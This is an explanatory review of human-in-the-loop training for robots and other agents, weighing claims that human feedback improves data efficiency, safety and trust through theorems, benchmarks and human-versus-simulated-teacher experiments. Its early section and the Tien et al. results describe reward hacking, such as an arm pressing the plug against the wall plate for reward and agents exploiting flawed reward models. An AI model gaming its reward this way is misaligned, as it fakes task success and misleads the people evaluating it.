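# Human feedback in training autonomous agents: the evidence on data efficiency, safety and trust

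## How people train autonomous agents, and the three claims about it

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses its own actions step by step, such as a robot arm, a self-driving car, a game-playing program or a language model that carries out tasks on a computer. In human-in-the-loop training, a person's input during learning changes what the agent learns. The person may show the agent what to do, take over when it goes wrong, tell it how well it did, or pick the better of two attempts. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to clicker training for dogs and to 1990s work in which people scored the candidate solutions of evolutionary algorithms.

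Researchers who favour training agents with human feedback commonly claim that it saves data, makes the agents safer and makes people trust them more. Each claim covers several quantities that can move in opposite directions.

### A policy, a reward and a plug

An autonomous agent might be a robot arm that has to push a plug into a wall socket. Several times a second, the arm receives a description of its situation, called the state, which consists of a camera image, the angles of its joints and the force on its gripper. It then makes a small movement, called the action. The policy is the rule for choosing an action based on the state. It is usually a neural network, and for each state it assigns a probability to every possible action.

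Reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error. After each action the arm receives a reward, a number computed by a formula that an engineer wrote in advance. The simplest formula gives 1 when the plug is fully in and 0 otherwise. The return of an attempt is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less, as in r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1. The learning program repeatedly runs attempts and makes the actions that led to high returns more probable, in search of the policy with the highest expected return.

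*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains why the reward is a weak spot. With the simple formula, an untrained arm moves about in front of the wall, scores 0 nearly every time and has almost nothing to learn from. The engineer can add a reward for bringing the plug close to the socket, but the arm may then get the best score by pressing the plug against the wall plate and staying there. This is usually called reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without achieving the intended result.

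Every attempt on a physical robot also takes real time and may break something. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) names costly data and safety risks as the main limits on trial and error with real robots. It presents a human operator who can step in as a practical way around them.

### What the person gives and what the learner gets

A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task. The person steers the arm with a joystick, or takes hold of it and guides it to the socket, while a computer stores each state and the action chosen there. Behaviour cloning then trains the policy to copy those actions, with no trial and error. The learner gets an example action for every moment of the attempt, but the person has to be able to do the task through the robot's body. Baraka, Idrees and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Interactive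 Robot Learning*, add that demonstrating can be a nuisance and that demonstrations cover only some of the situations the robot will meet.

Errors compound when demonstrations cover only some of the states a policy can reach. A skilled demonstrator brings the plug straight to the socket, but the copied policy drifts a few millimetres to one side and reaches a state that isn't in any recording. Its next action there is close to a guess, so it drifts further. This mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the learner reaches is called covariate shift. Celemin and colleagues do not count plain behaviour cloning as interactive, because the recordings exist before learning starts and the teacher never sees their effect. Many systems start from demonstrations and then add another kind of input.

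Intervention addresses covariate shift directly by giving the learner corrections in the states its own mistakes lead to. The arm runs its own policy while a person watches. When the plug is about to jam, the person takes over, steers it free and hands back control. According to the overview in *UniIntervene++* (2026), methods differ in who decides on the takeover. In HG-DAgger the human supervisor decides, while ThriftyDAgger uses measures of novelty and risk. HIL-SERL, a system for physical robots, combines takeovers with reinforcement learning and stores the corrective steps in both the demonstrations and the arm's own experience.

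Somebody has to watch the training, including the long stretches in which nothing goes wrong. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) calls this the "human bottleneck", since fatigue, slow reactions and cost limit how long and how widely such training can run. An emergency stop takes less effort, because the person blocks the movement without showing a better one, but it gives the learner so little information that Kaufmann and colleagues recommend it only as a supplement.

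With evaluative feedback, the person only rates what the agent does, for example by pressing a button for good or bad after a robot arm moves. The person has to understand the task but does not need to know how to control the arm. The learner gets little information from each rating, because "bad" does not show which movement would have been right. Celemin and colleagues also warn that one mistaken punishment can take many further ratings to undo.

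It is also unclear what the number means. If the learning program treats it as an ordinary reward, an arm that earns approval each time it nears the socket may collect more by repeatedly approaching and backing off than by finishing the job. TAMER, an influential method from 2008, instead treats the rating as a judgment that already accounts for long-term consequences. COACH, a later method, treats it as a measure of how much better or worse the action was than what the current policy usually does.

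Preference feedback asks for a choice: the person watches two short clips of the arm and picks the better one. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the standard way of turning such choices into a reward. A second network, the reward model, gives each clip a score R, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference in scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

If the two clips have equal scores, the probability that a person chooses clip A is 0.5. The probability rises to 0.73 if clip A leads by one point and to 0.95 if it leads by three. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The arm then learns by trial and error, using the reward model's scores instead of the engineer's formula.

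The person needs no skill with the robot and does not have to be there while it runs. This is partly why developers use the same procedure, with text in place of movement, to train language models. But one choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information. It does not show whether either clip was good, and Baraka and colleagues point out that people find it hard to compare two attempts when both are bad. The arm also still has to do all its own exploring.

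### Training an agent and supervising a finished one

All four kinds of input alter the policy, which distinguishes training from supervision. Suppose the finished arm works in a factory and an operator stops it whenever a loose cable gets in the way. This counts as training only if the system stores the stops and uses them to update the policy. Otherwise the arm will make the same movement the next time a cable is in the way, and the operator has only supervised it.

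Celemin and colleagues distinguish a human in the learning loop from a human in the execution loop. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, divide a system's life into development, learning, evaluation and deployment, and note that developers may let a deployed agent keep learning, so an operator can be in both loops at once. The distinction matters most for safety, because protection that depends on an operator stopping the agent ends when the operator leaves, whereas a safer policy would keep working.

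### The three claims

Of the three claims, researchers state data efficiency most plainly. Baraka and colleagues write that with interactive teaching "robots can achieve greater sample efficiency", because people bring knowledge of the task. Retzlaff and colleagues expect human feedback to "enhance sample efficiency" and possibly shorten training. *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arabneydi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) lists "Faster training & less computation" among its method's features.

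Definitions of efficiency differ. Baraka and colleagues define sample efficiency by how much data or how many interactions a robot needs to reach a given level of performance. Celemin and colleagues use "data efficiency" for the amount of human data needed. A method could do well on one definition and badly on the other.

The safety claim also shifts in meaning. Baraka and colleagues are describing the training period when they write that robots can "explore more meaningfully and safely" because people can "prevent catastrophic failures". Arabneydi and colleagues call the resulting systems "safer and more reliable" when circumstances change, which is closer to a claim about the agent in use. Baraka and colleagues also suggest that a car which learns from its occupants may help them "feel more secure", a claim about how people feel. Baraka and colleagues concede that safety is "still a major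 challenge", partly because people give dangerous teaching signals, some by mistake and some on purpose.

The claim about trust is the least developed of the three. Baraka and colleagues imagine a physiotherapy robot that therapists and patients can teach, "potentially fostering trust and engagement", and they hope that robots with a better model of what people believe about them will improve "trust calibration". Retzlaff and colleagues mostly expect trust to come from explanations of the agent's behaviour rather than from teaching it. They judge that many human-in-the-loop approaches "fail to gain (and deserve) the user's trust". The distinction between gaining and deserving trust matters because people can also trust a robot that does not deserve it. The survey warns that people tend to humanise robots and so overestimate them.

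For the plug-inserting arm, the claims break down into things that an experimenter could record:

| Claim | Part | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Data efficiency | Agent experience | Attempts needed before the arm succeeds nine times in ten |
| Data efficiency | Elapsed time | Hours from the first attempt to that success rate |
| Data efficiency | Human time | Minutes a person spends demonstrating, watching, correcting or judging |
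| Safety | Training-time harm | Bent pins, broken sockets and collisions while the arm is still learning |
| Safety | Safety after training | The same damage per thousand attempts with no trainer present |
| Safety | Perceived safety | How safe people near the arm say they feel |
| Trust | Attitude | Questionnaire answers on whether the arm will serve the user's goals when the outcome is uncertain |
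| Trust | Reliance | How often the user lets the arm work without checking it or taking over |
| Trust | Calibration | How closely the user's trust matches the arm's real success rate |

### How one part improves while another gets worse

Some invented figures show the problem for data efficiency. After an engineer spends 10 minutes setting it up, the robot arm needs 1,000 attempts of 30 seconds each to learn a task alone, which takes a little over eight hours. If a person watches and intervenes, it needs 200 attempts, which take 100 minutes. Agent experience falls to a fifth and elapsed time falls by nearly as much, but human time, including setup, rises from 10 minutes to 110. Intervention saves money only if the 400 minutes of robot time it saves cost more than the 100 minutes of human time it adds.

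Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *E2HiL* that existing methods need a lot of intervention and therefore a lot of labour, and they count interventions separately from success. This is better than counting attempts alone, but it still doesn't measure human time, because a person who steps in five times in an hour has usually watched for the whole hour. Preference feedback can have the opposite problem, needing only a few minutes of clicking but then a very long run of trial and error.

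A vigilant trainer can make the arm safer during training but less safe afterwards. If the person always takes over just before the plug jams, nothing breaks during training, but the arm never experiences a jam or learns how to get out of one. When it first works alone, it may be less prepared than an arm that bent some pins while learning. Perceived safety can differ from actual safety both during and after training. A slow, smooth arm may feel harmless to the people beside it while it presses hard enough to crack the socket.

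A higher trust score is not in itself a good result. Someone who has spent an afternoon correcting the arm may come to think well of it and stop checking its work, which means attitude and reliance have both risen. If the arm still fails one time in five, calibration may have got worse. A teacher who has seen every failure can also end up trusting an unreliable arm less, and is right to.

Reliance is hard to measure during training. *UniIntervene++* mentions an earlier system, Sirius, that treats takeovers both as corrections and as evidence about human trust. But a teacher may take over from a robot arm that would have succeeded, to give it a cleaner example, or may let it continue out of boredom rather than trust.

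### What a fair comparison would look like

The basic test of whether human feedback improves data efficiency is to compare a learner that receives it with the same learner trained without it. Both should use the same algorithm, reward and prerecorded demonstrations. Many current systems combine demonstrations, reinforcement learning and live intervention, so if the comparison learner starts from nothing, the result can't show which of these caused the improvement. The result should also report what each of the three requires, including human time, because leaving that out makes human feedback look more efficient than it is.

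A harder test is to replace the person with an automatic substitute. If the substitute does as well, correction was useful but didn't have to come from a human. Liu and colleagues propose AutoSERL, which aims to supply corrective supervision without a human. In *UniIntervene++*, a second learning program selects the corrections and when to make them, with human takeover as a fallback.

A substitute of this kind differs from a simulated teacher, a program that stands in for a person in an experiment and usually computes its feedback from the true reward. Collecting real feedback means building an interface and coping with delays and inconsistent answers, and Kaufmann and colleagues think this may be why so many studies simulate it. Experiments with a simulated teacher can measure how many labels an algorithm needs, but not how many hours people would spend providing them or whether people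 would feel safe with the agent and trust it.

To test safety during training, researchers should compare a robot arm that has a human trainer with both an unprotected arm and one that has a simple automatic guard, such as a force limit that halts the movement. The guarded arm is needed because the unprotected arm is easy to improve on. To test safety after training, they should remove the trainer and the guard, then run each policy on the same set of sockets, including awkward ones.

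The effect on trust is the hardest of the three to isolate. People who taught the arm may trust it more simply because their teaching improved it. A clean test therefore needs to compare people who teach an arm with people who watch an equally successful arm learn from a program. Experimenters can guarantee equal success rates by fixing the arms' progress in advance, but then the first group only believes that it is teaching.

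## What mathematical results say about feedback, data and errors

Theorists study human feedback by replacing the person with an idealised expert and working out how much harm the agent's mistakes can do. Their results are relevant to data efficiency and safety during training. A theorem holds for every system that meets its assumptions, so researchers mostly disagree about whether real robots and teachers meet them.

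### How copying errors compound

The standard account comes from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. A task lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1, so no attempt can cost more than T. A policy trained by behaviour cloning differs from the expert with probability e per step, averaged over the states the expert visits. They restate an earlier bound:

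cost of the clone ≤ cost of the expert + e·T²

The clone has T chances to make its first mistake, each with probability e. After that mistake it may be in states that no recording covers, where it can perform as badly as possible at each of up to T remaining steps. Multiplying these gives e·T².

With T = 100 and e = 0.01, the bound e·T² is 100, which is the maximum possible cost of any attempt, so the bound guarantees nothing. A real clone may do better. Suppose it has a 1% chance per step of leaving the demonstrated path and then incurs a cost of 1 at every step to the end, because no recording shows how to return. Its expected cost is about 37. If e is 0.001, the bound is 10 and the expected cost in the same example is about 5.

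DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the method Ross and colleagues propose for filling the gap in the recordings. The expert first does the task and the program trains a policy on the result. Then the policy runs, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. The program adds these labels to the old data, retrains on everything and runs the new policy. The dataset gradually fills with recoveries from the learner's own mistakes, and the bound becomes

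cost of the learner ≤ cost of the expert + u·e·T

plus a small constant. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert handled everything after it. In the example, if an expert could steer back at once, u is 1 and the extra cost is at most about 1 instead of 100. If recovery costs 5, the extra cost is at most about 5. But if one mistake can ruin the whole attempt, as when a robot arm snaps the plug it is holding, u is close to T and the bound is back at 100.

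This formula also defines e differently, as the error rate in the states the learner visits. Those states are messier than the expert's, and a policy that errs 1% of the time on the expert's path might err 5% of the time on its own path. The guarantee also takes many rounds of labelling. For a fixed number of attempts per round, Ross and colleagues prove it for a number of rounds that grows with the square of T, though they suggest a finer analysis could bring this close to T. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, cautions that DAgger's bounds do not guarantee performance from a finite amount of data.

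### When recordings are enough

The gap between T² and T became a common argument for interactive teaching. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of the gap came from how earlier theorists trained and analysed the clone.

They train the clone with the logarithmic loss, which developers also use for language models. At each step the penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability that the clone gave to the expert's action. Summed over an attempt, the penalties depend on how likely the clone was to reproduce the whole attempt, not on how many single steps it got right. The proof then considers an expert who always does the same thing in the same state. As long as the clone agrees with this expert, both pass through the same states, so the chance that they disagree at some point in an attempt is the same whichever of them is in control. Switching from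 the expert's states to the clone's therefore adds no error.

Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, the learner chooses among N candidate policies, the expert's policy is one of them, and n is the number of recorded attempts. With probability at least 1 − δ,

expert's return − clone's return ≤ 8·T·ln(2N/δ) / n

With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 recordings and δ = 0.05, the clone loses at most about 8.5 points out of a possible 100 when T = 100, and 17 out of 200 when T = 200. Keeping the loss to at most 8.5 points in the longer task requires twice as many recordings, rather than the four times as many required under the older analysis. If the reward comes only at the end and never exceeds 1, the bound does not depend on the length of the task.

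The e·T² bound still holds. Ross and colleagues take the error rate e as given, whereas Foster and colleagues start from the number of recordings and prove that errors become rare enough. In the example, 1,000 recordings keep the chance of any disagreement in a 100-step attempt below 8.5%, while an error rate of 0.01 allows about one disagreement per attempt.

Foster and colleagues also prove that interaction can't improve on this in general. For any learning method, there is a problem with only two candidate experts in which the expected loss is at least a constant times T/n, even if u is 1 and the expert labels every state the learner visits.

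So the general advantage of interaction disappears if the learner's network can represent the expert's policy, if it uses the same parameters at every step, and if effort is measured by the number of whole attempts the expert labels. In practice, nearly all learners share parameters across steps. DAgger keeps its advantage if the learner has a separate rule for each step.

### Where interaction keeps its advantage

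The learner's network often can't represent the expert's policy. A person teaching an arm to insert a plug may look directly at the socket while the gripper blocks the arm's camera, so no policy based on the camera image can match the person's. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls the resulting error irreducible because neither a better algorithm nor more computation removes it. For one common measure of this mismatch, Foster and colleagues find that a clone's loss can again grow with T². They leave open how much interaction would help. But DAgger's bound does not require the network to match the expert, so its extra loss still grows with u·T as long as the unavoidable error is no worse in the states the learner visits. This seems a stronger argument for live correction than the original, because it rests on a limitation that real robots have.

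Foster and colleagues also construct a two-step task in which the expert's first move follows a complicated pattern, but any first move is easy to correct at the second step. A clone has to learn the pattern. An agent trained with DAgger can ignore it and learn the correction, which takes only a few attempts. Foster and colleagues call the example "somewhat contrived", though a teacher who makes complicated, clumsy moves before settling down would create a similar problem.

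The result also changes if effort is measured in labelled states instead of whole attempts, as in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024). The paper's method, STAGGER, runs the current policy, picks one state from the run, asks the expert for the right action there and immediately updates the policy. Ignoring constants, STAGGER has the better guarantee if one such answer takes less than T/u times as much effort as one step of a recording. For T = 100, that limit is 100 times the effort when u = 1 and five times when u = 20.

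Whether this saves human time depends on how long it takes to label a single state compared with demonstrating one step. A person who demonstrates a 100-step task labels 100 states in the time the task takes. A person shown a single state has to work out what is going on before answering, which may well take more than five times as long as demonstrating one step. Li and Zhang treat this ratio as a constant that depends on the application.

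Robots pose a more serious problem for the case for recordings. A robot's action is a set of continuous numbers, such as joint speeds, and a learner almost never reproduces them exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that Foster and colleagues' guarantee relies on a kind of exact matching that is not feasible with continuous actions. They prove that a clone's error in use can exceed its error on the recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where small disturbances die out by themselves.

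The proof involves two possible machines, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own machine steady but would destabilise the other, and there are too few recordings to show which machine the learner has. Doing nothing is safe on both machines but doesn't copy the expert. Any smooth, predictable policy that copies the expert makes one of the machines unstable, and small errors then grow at every step.

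This is a worst case. In Foster and colleagues' test on a simulated walking figure with continuous actions, the loss did not grow with the length of the task. Simchowitz and colleagues identify ways around the problem, such as policies that commit to several actions at a time, or demonstrations that vary enough to cover the states around the ideal path. But if the machine itself may be unstable, no method that uses only recordings avoids the exponential growth. The learner then needs more information, though not necessarily from a person. Knowing how the machine responds to each action would also be enough, and a robot could learn some of that by trial and error.

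### How much information a choice carries

Preference feedback has limits that don't depend on the robot. An equivalent form of the Bradley–Terry formula is

ln [ P(A preferred to B) / P(B preferred to A) ] = R(A) − R(B)

The predicted choices depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 50 points to every score doesn't change them. Comparisons can therefore show whether one behaviour is better than another, but not whether either is good enough, however many are collected.

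With at most one bit per choice, each answer can at best halve a list of candidates. Singling out one of 1,024 behaviours takes at least 10 answers, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and this assumes that every answer is right. If a fraction p of the answers is wrong, each answer carries

1 + p·log₂ p + (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits. For p = 0.1 this is 0.531, and 10/0.531 is about 19. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) describes such a search as sending a message of log₂ n bits through a noisy channel, where n is the number of candidates. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) contains a proof that a search with a small chance of failure needs at least about this many answers on average.

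The Bradley–Terry model links the error rate to how close the two behaviours are. If every comparison had the same gap in score, the minimum would be:

| Lead of the better behaviour, in points | Choices that go to the worse one | Bits per choice | Fewest choices to find one of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0% | 1 | 10 |
| 2.2 | 10% | 0.53 | about 19 |
| 1.1 | 25% | 0.19 | about 53 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 0.03 | about 344 |

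Training needs more comparisons in its later stages, when the attempts being compared are all about equally good. The figure of 10 is optimistic because it assumes that each question halves the remaining candidates. If a person can only compare two behaviours at a time and the behaviours have nothing in common, finding the best of 1,024 takes 1,023 comparisons, since every other behaviour has to lose at least once. A reward model needs fewer comparisons only if it can use a judgment about one clip to predict judgments about similar clips.

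Having more people label each comparison reduces the effect of random mistakes but not of a shared bias. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) gives a lower limit on the total reward that any learner loses over a training run when the labels deviate from the true preferences. The limit is the larger of two quantities. The first comes from chance and halves when four times as many people label each comparison. The second is the total deviation of the labels from the true preferences, which does not change with the number of people.

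### Bounds on harm while someone can take over

The safety results concern an agent that learns by trial and error while a guardian blocks its dangerous actions. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, bound V, the expected number of unsafe steps during training, with later steps counting for less by the factor γ:

V ≤ ε/(1 − γ) × (1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ))

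- ε is the highest chance, in any state, that the expert itself acts unsafely. If the expert did all the driving, V would be at most ε/(1 − γ), which is why the bracket begins with 1.
- 1/η covers unsafe actions that the guardian lets through. It lets the agent act if the expert's own policy gives the action a probability density of at least η, so a higher η means a stricter guardian.
- γK/(1 − γ) covers later trouble. A permitted action may lead to a state from which the expert goes on to fail. K is the size of the largest set of actions that the guardian permits in any state, and it shrinks as η rises.

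With the illustrative values γ = 0.99, ε = 0.001, η = 0.05 and K = 1, an expert driving alone would have a V of at most 0.1. The bound for the agent with its guardian is 0.1 × (1 + 20 + 99) = 12, while failing at every step would give 100. The agent's guarantee is therefore 120 times weaker than the expert's, mostly because of the last term.

The expert in this work is a trained driving policy, with a person only in a preliminary test. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, put a person in its place. A program can't read off the probability that a person would give to an action, so they replace ε/η with κ, the chance that the person fails to step in when the agent proposes something unsafe:

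V ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × (ε + κ + γεK/(1 − γ))

K now stands for the person's tolerance, and it grows if they give the agent more freedom. The theorem as printed has ε² in the last term, but the preceding line of the proof gives ε. With the values above, the last term is 0.099 with ε and 0.000099 with ε².

Both proofs also have a weak step, in which they replace the agent's probability density with 1. This is harmless when the agent chooses among a few separate actions, but steering and braking are continuous, and a density can exceed 1 if the agent has settled on a narrow range of movements. An agent that kept proposing the one dangerous swerve its guardian overlooks could exceed the bound. The formulas are therefore more useful for showing which quantities matter than as guarantees for a particular car. They also apply only while the guardian is present, not when the finished agent acts alone.

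A simpler calculation shows the scale of the problem. Suppose training takes a million steps, the agent proposes something dangerous once in a thousand steps, and the supervisor misses 1% of these proposals. The expected number of harms is

1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10

If an agent proposes 1,000 dangerous actions and its supervisor misses 1% of them, supervision prevents 99% of the harm, but ten dangerous actions are still expected to get through. That is acceptable if each one bends a pin while a robot arm is being trained, but not if each one is a collision at full speed. To bring the expected number below one, the supervisor must miss fewer than one dangerous proposal in a thousand, or the agent must make fewer dangerous proposals.

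A person also has to watch all million steps, unless the agent can tell when it needs help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do before it acts. Because some mistakes can't be undone, the agent's score is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. Their first theorem shows that, in the worst case, an agent that doesn't keep asking at a steady rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty.

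Plaut and colleagues prove a better result for cases where the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn, in a precise technical sense. With their method, the share of steps the agent spends asking for advice and its extra risk compared with the mentor both fall towards zero over time. The proof also assumes that advice carries over, so that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. This assumption is the doubtful one for a physical robot, because two camera images of a plug can look almost the same even when the pins are already touching the edge of the socket in one of them.

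### What the proofs require of the person

These theorems mostly measure the learner against its teacher, so an agent that perfectly copies an incompetent teacher counts as a success. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a theory of learning from emergency stops, also requires an expert who knows the best possible policy. Real corrections can be far from optimal. *Q-OIL* (2026), for example, reports that people's takeovers were worse than their demonstrations.

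The idealised expert is also always attentive. In DAgger, the expert labels every state the learner reaches. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), constantly switching control between policy and person makes it hard for experts to give good corrections in practice. In the driving bound, ε and κ have to hold in every state, so if the supervisor habitually misjudges one kind of situation, κ rises for the entire calculation.

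Foster and colleagues prove that if the expert sometimes acts differently in the same state, the loss may shrink only with the square root of the number of recordings. Halving the loss then takes four times as many recordings instead of twice as many, and interaction doesn't remove this penalty in general. The result also assumes that the expert's habits stay fixed, but Celemin and colleagues note that human teachers have to adapt to the learner's changing behaviour, so their habits change during training.

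None of the theorems is about trust. The most closely related quantity is κ, because a person who trusts the agent more may watch it less closely, but the proofs treat κ as a fixed limit. If the supervisor in the million-step example became less attentive and missed 5% of the dangerous proposals throughout a full run, the expected number of harms would rise from 10 to 50.

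## Experiments with simulated teachers and with real people

Like the theorems, most experiments on human feedback involve no real people and use a simulated teacher. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) give two reasons for this in *B-Pref*. Researchers need to test many algorithms quickly, which is impractical with real people, and they cannot check how well an agent has learned a person's true reward because that reward is unknown.

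Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024. Fewer than half had tested their algorithm on people other than the authors, and only 41% of those, at most nine studies, included non-experts.

### How a program takes a person's place

B-Pref is a set of standard tests for preference feedback. Its four simulated tasks are walking on two legs, walking on four legs, and two robot-arm jobs called Button Press and Sweep Into. Each task has a reward formula written by an engineer. This true reward is hidden from the agent but available to the simulated teacher. When the algorithm presents two clips, the teacher adds up the true reward in each and picks the clip with the higher total.

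The algorithm learns from these choices as it would from a person's. The researchers then divide the agent's true reward by what the same kind of agent earns when it trains on the true reward directly. A score of 1 means that both agents earned the same amount.

A teacher like this never makes a mistake. To bring it closer to a person, Lee and colleagues add one fault at a time:

- **Mistakes.** The program reverses one answer in ten, chosen at random.
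- **Random choice.** The program picks each clip with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry formula, so most errors fall on pairs that are nearly equal.
- **Short-sightedness.** A reward earned k steps before the end of the clip counts only 0.9ᵏ as much. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten steps then carry about 65% of the weight and the first step almost none.
- **Skipped questions.** The program throws out a pair if neither clip reaches a minimum total, set at 10% of what the current agent earns on average in a clip of that length.
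- **Ties.** The program calls two clips equal if their totals differ by less than that same amount.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that each fault on its own may not match how people really behave. They chose the faults so that they could study each effect separately.

### What each fault costs

Lee and colleagues report that algorithms handled skipped questions and ties well but often performed badly when some answers were wrong. Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022), in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this for PEBBLE, the stronger of the two algorithms in B-Pref. The scores below are for the largest number of answers they tried on each task, averaged over all of training, so a slow start lowers them even if the agent ends up performing well.

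| Simulated teacher | Two-legged walking, 1,000 answers | Four-legged walking, 2,000 answers | Button Press, 20,000 answers | Sweep Into, 20,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Mistakes | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Random choice | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Short-sighted | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Skips questions | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Allows ties | 0.88 | 1.1 | 0.77 | 0.51 |

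Reversing a tenth of the answers cuts the score by 11% on two-legged walking, 21% on Button Press, 41% on four-legged walking and 51% on Sweep Into. A short-sighted teacher lowers the score by between 1% and 11%. Each figure is an average of ten runs that varied a lot, so differences of less than about 0.1 could easily be chance, but the two largest drops are too big for that. The skipping teacher here is milder than the one in B-Pref, because it discards 10% of the pairs at random rather than the pairs in which both clips are bad.

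Random reversals probably do so much damage because they also affect the easy questions. The Bradley–Terry model allows for errors on close pairs, but if a teacher prefers a fall to a clean stride, the reward model has to change its scores a great deal to make that answer plausible. This would explain why the random-choice teacher, whose errors are mostly on close pairs, does less harm on three of the tasks. It doesn't explain four-legged walking, where both kinds of error do about the same harm.

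The same results give a rough estimate of how many extra answers are needed to make up for mistakes. On two-legged walking, 1,000 answers with a tenth reversed worked about as well as 500 perfect ones (0.76 against 0.74). On Sweep Into, 20,000 flawed answers roughly matched 10,000 perfect ones. That is close to the doubling that the information limit on comparisons implies for a 10% error rate. Four-legged walking needed a larger increase, since 2,000 flawed answers did no better than 500 perfect ones.

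More surprisingly, the last row of the table shows that on four-legged walking, a teacher that admits ties did better than the "perfect" teacher, which always names the clip with the higher total. Lee and colleagues found the same. Forcing a choice between two nearly identical clips makes the reward model learn a difference that hardly matters, so a person who often answers "about the same" may be more useful than the "perfect" teacher.

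### What these experiments mean by efficiency

Algorithms in this research have become much more efficient, meaning that they need fewer answers from the teacher. Metcalf and colleagues trained the reward model to also predict what happens after each action, using the agent's own unlabelled experience. With only 50 answers from a perfect teacher, the score rose from 0.21 to 0.66 on two-legged walking and from 0.38 to 0.83 on four-legged walking. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), which extends this work, reports that more complex tasks still need relatively many answers.

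An agent that needs few answers from a teacher can still need a lot of experience. The comparison agent, which has the true reward, usually learns faster than the agent with a teacher, so most scores are below 1. On four-legged walking, however, the improved algorithm scored as high as 1.4, so a learned reward can sometimes be easier to learn from than the engineer's formula. In general, though, preference feedback saves the work of writing a reward formula rather than agent experience. These experiments can't show that a teacher speeds up an agent that already has a formula.

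Experiments with simulated teachers also don't measure human time. If a person needed ten seconds to watch two clips and choose one, 1,000 answers would take just under three hours and 20,000 would take about 56 hours. A simulated teacher answers instantly, so an algorithm that needs 20,000 answers is as easy to test as one that needs 50.

A large number of answers also does not guarantee a good agent. Tien, He and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons. The models predicted new comparisons accurately, but agents trained on them earned very little of the true reward. The reward models consistently gave these poor agents higher scores than they gave agents trained on the true reward. Predicting a teacher's choices between existing clips is evidently easier than scoring the unfamiliar behaviour an agent finds when it searches for a high score.

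### How people's choices compare with the program's

Experiments with real teachers are older than the benchmark. In TAMER, Knox and Stone had a person rate the agent's behaviour with numbers, and a program learned to predict the ratings. Metcalf and colleagues object that people can't give such numbers reliably. In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues instead asked people to choose between clips, and made the approach work with modern neural networks. They also trained agents on both human and synthetic choices, and the human choices worked better on some tasks than on others.

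Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) made a larger comparison in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run, using labels from either a perfect simulated teacher or a crowd of paid volunteers. Each agent practised for 500,000 steps and received 1,000 labelled pairs in ten rounds, the last at step 190,000. Fifty people voted on each pair shown to the crowd, and the majority answer became the label. In all, 2,033 people gave about 280,000 judgments.

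| Part of training | Teacher | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the last round of feedback | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Program | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Program | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

While feedback continued, the agents did almost equally well whether people or the program gave it. Afterwards, the agents taught by the program did better, by a wide margin on the standing task. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people struggle to tell clips apart once the agent is close to the goal. That fits the walking task, where people and the program agreed less in the last two rounds, but it fits the standing task poorly, because agreement there rose slightly towards the end and the gap was still the largest. The reward models trained on people's answers may also have had faults that did little harm while new answers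 kept correcting them, but that the agents exploited during the 310,000 steps without feedback. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

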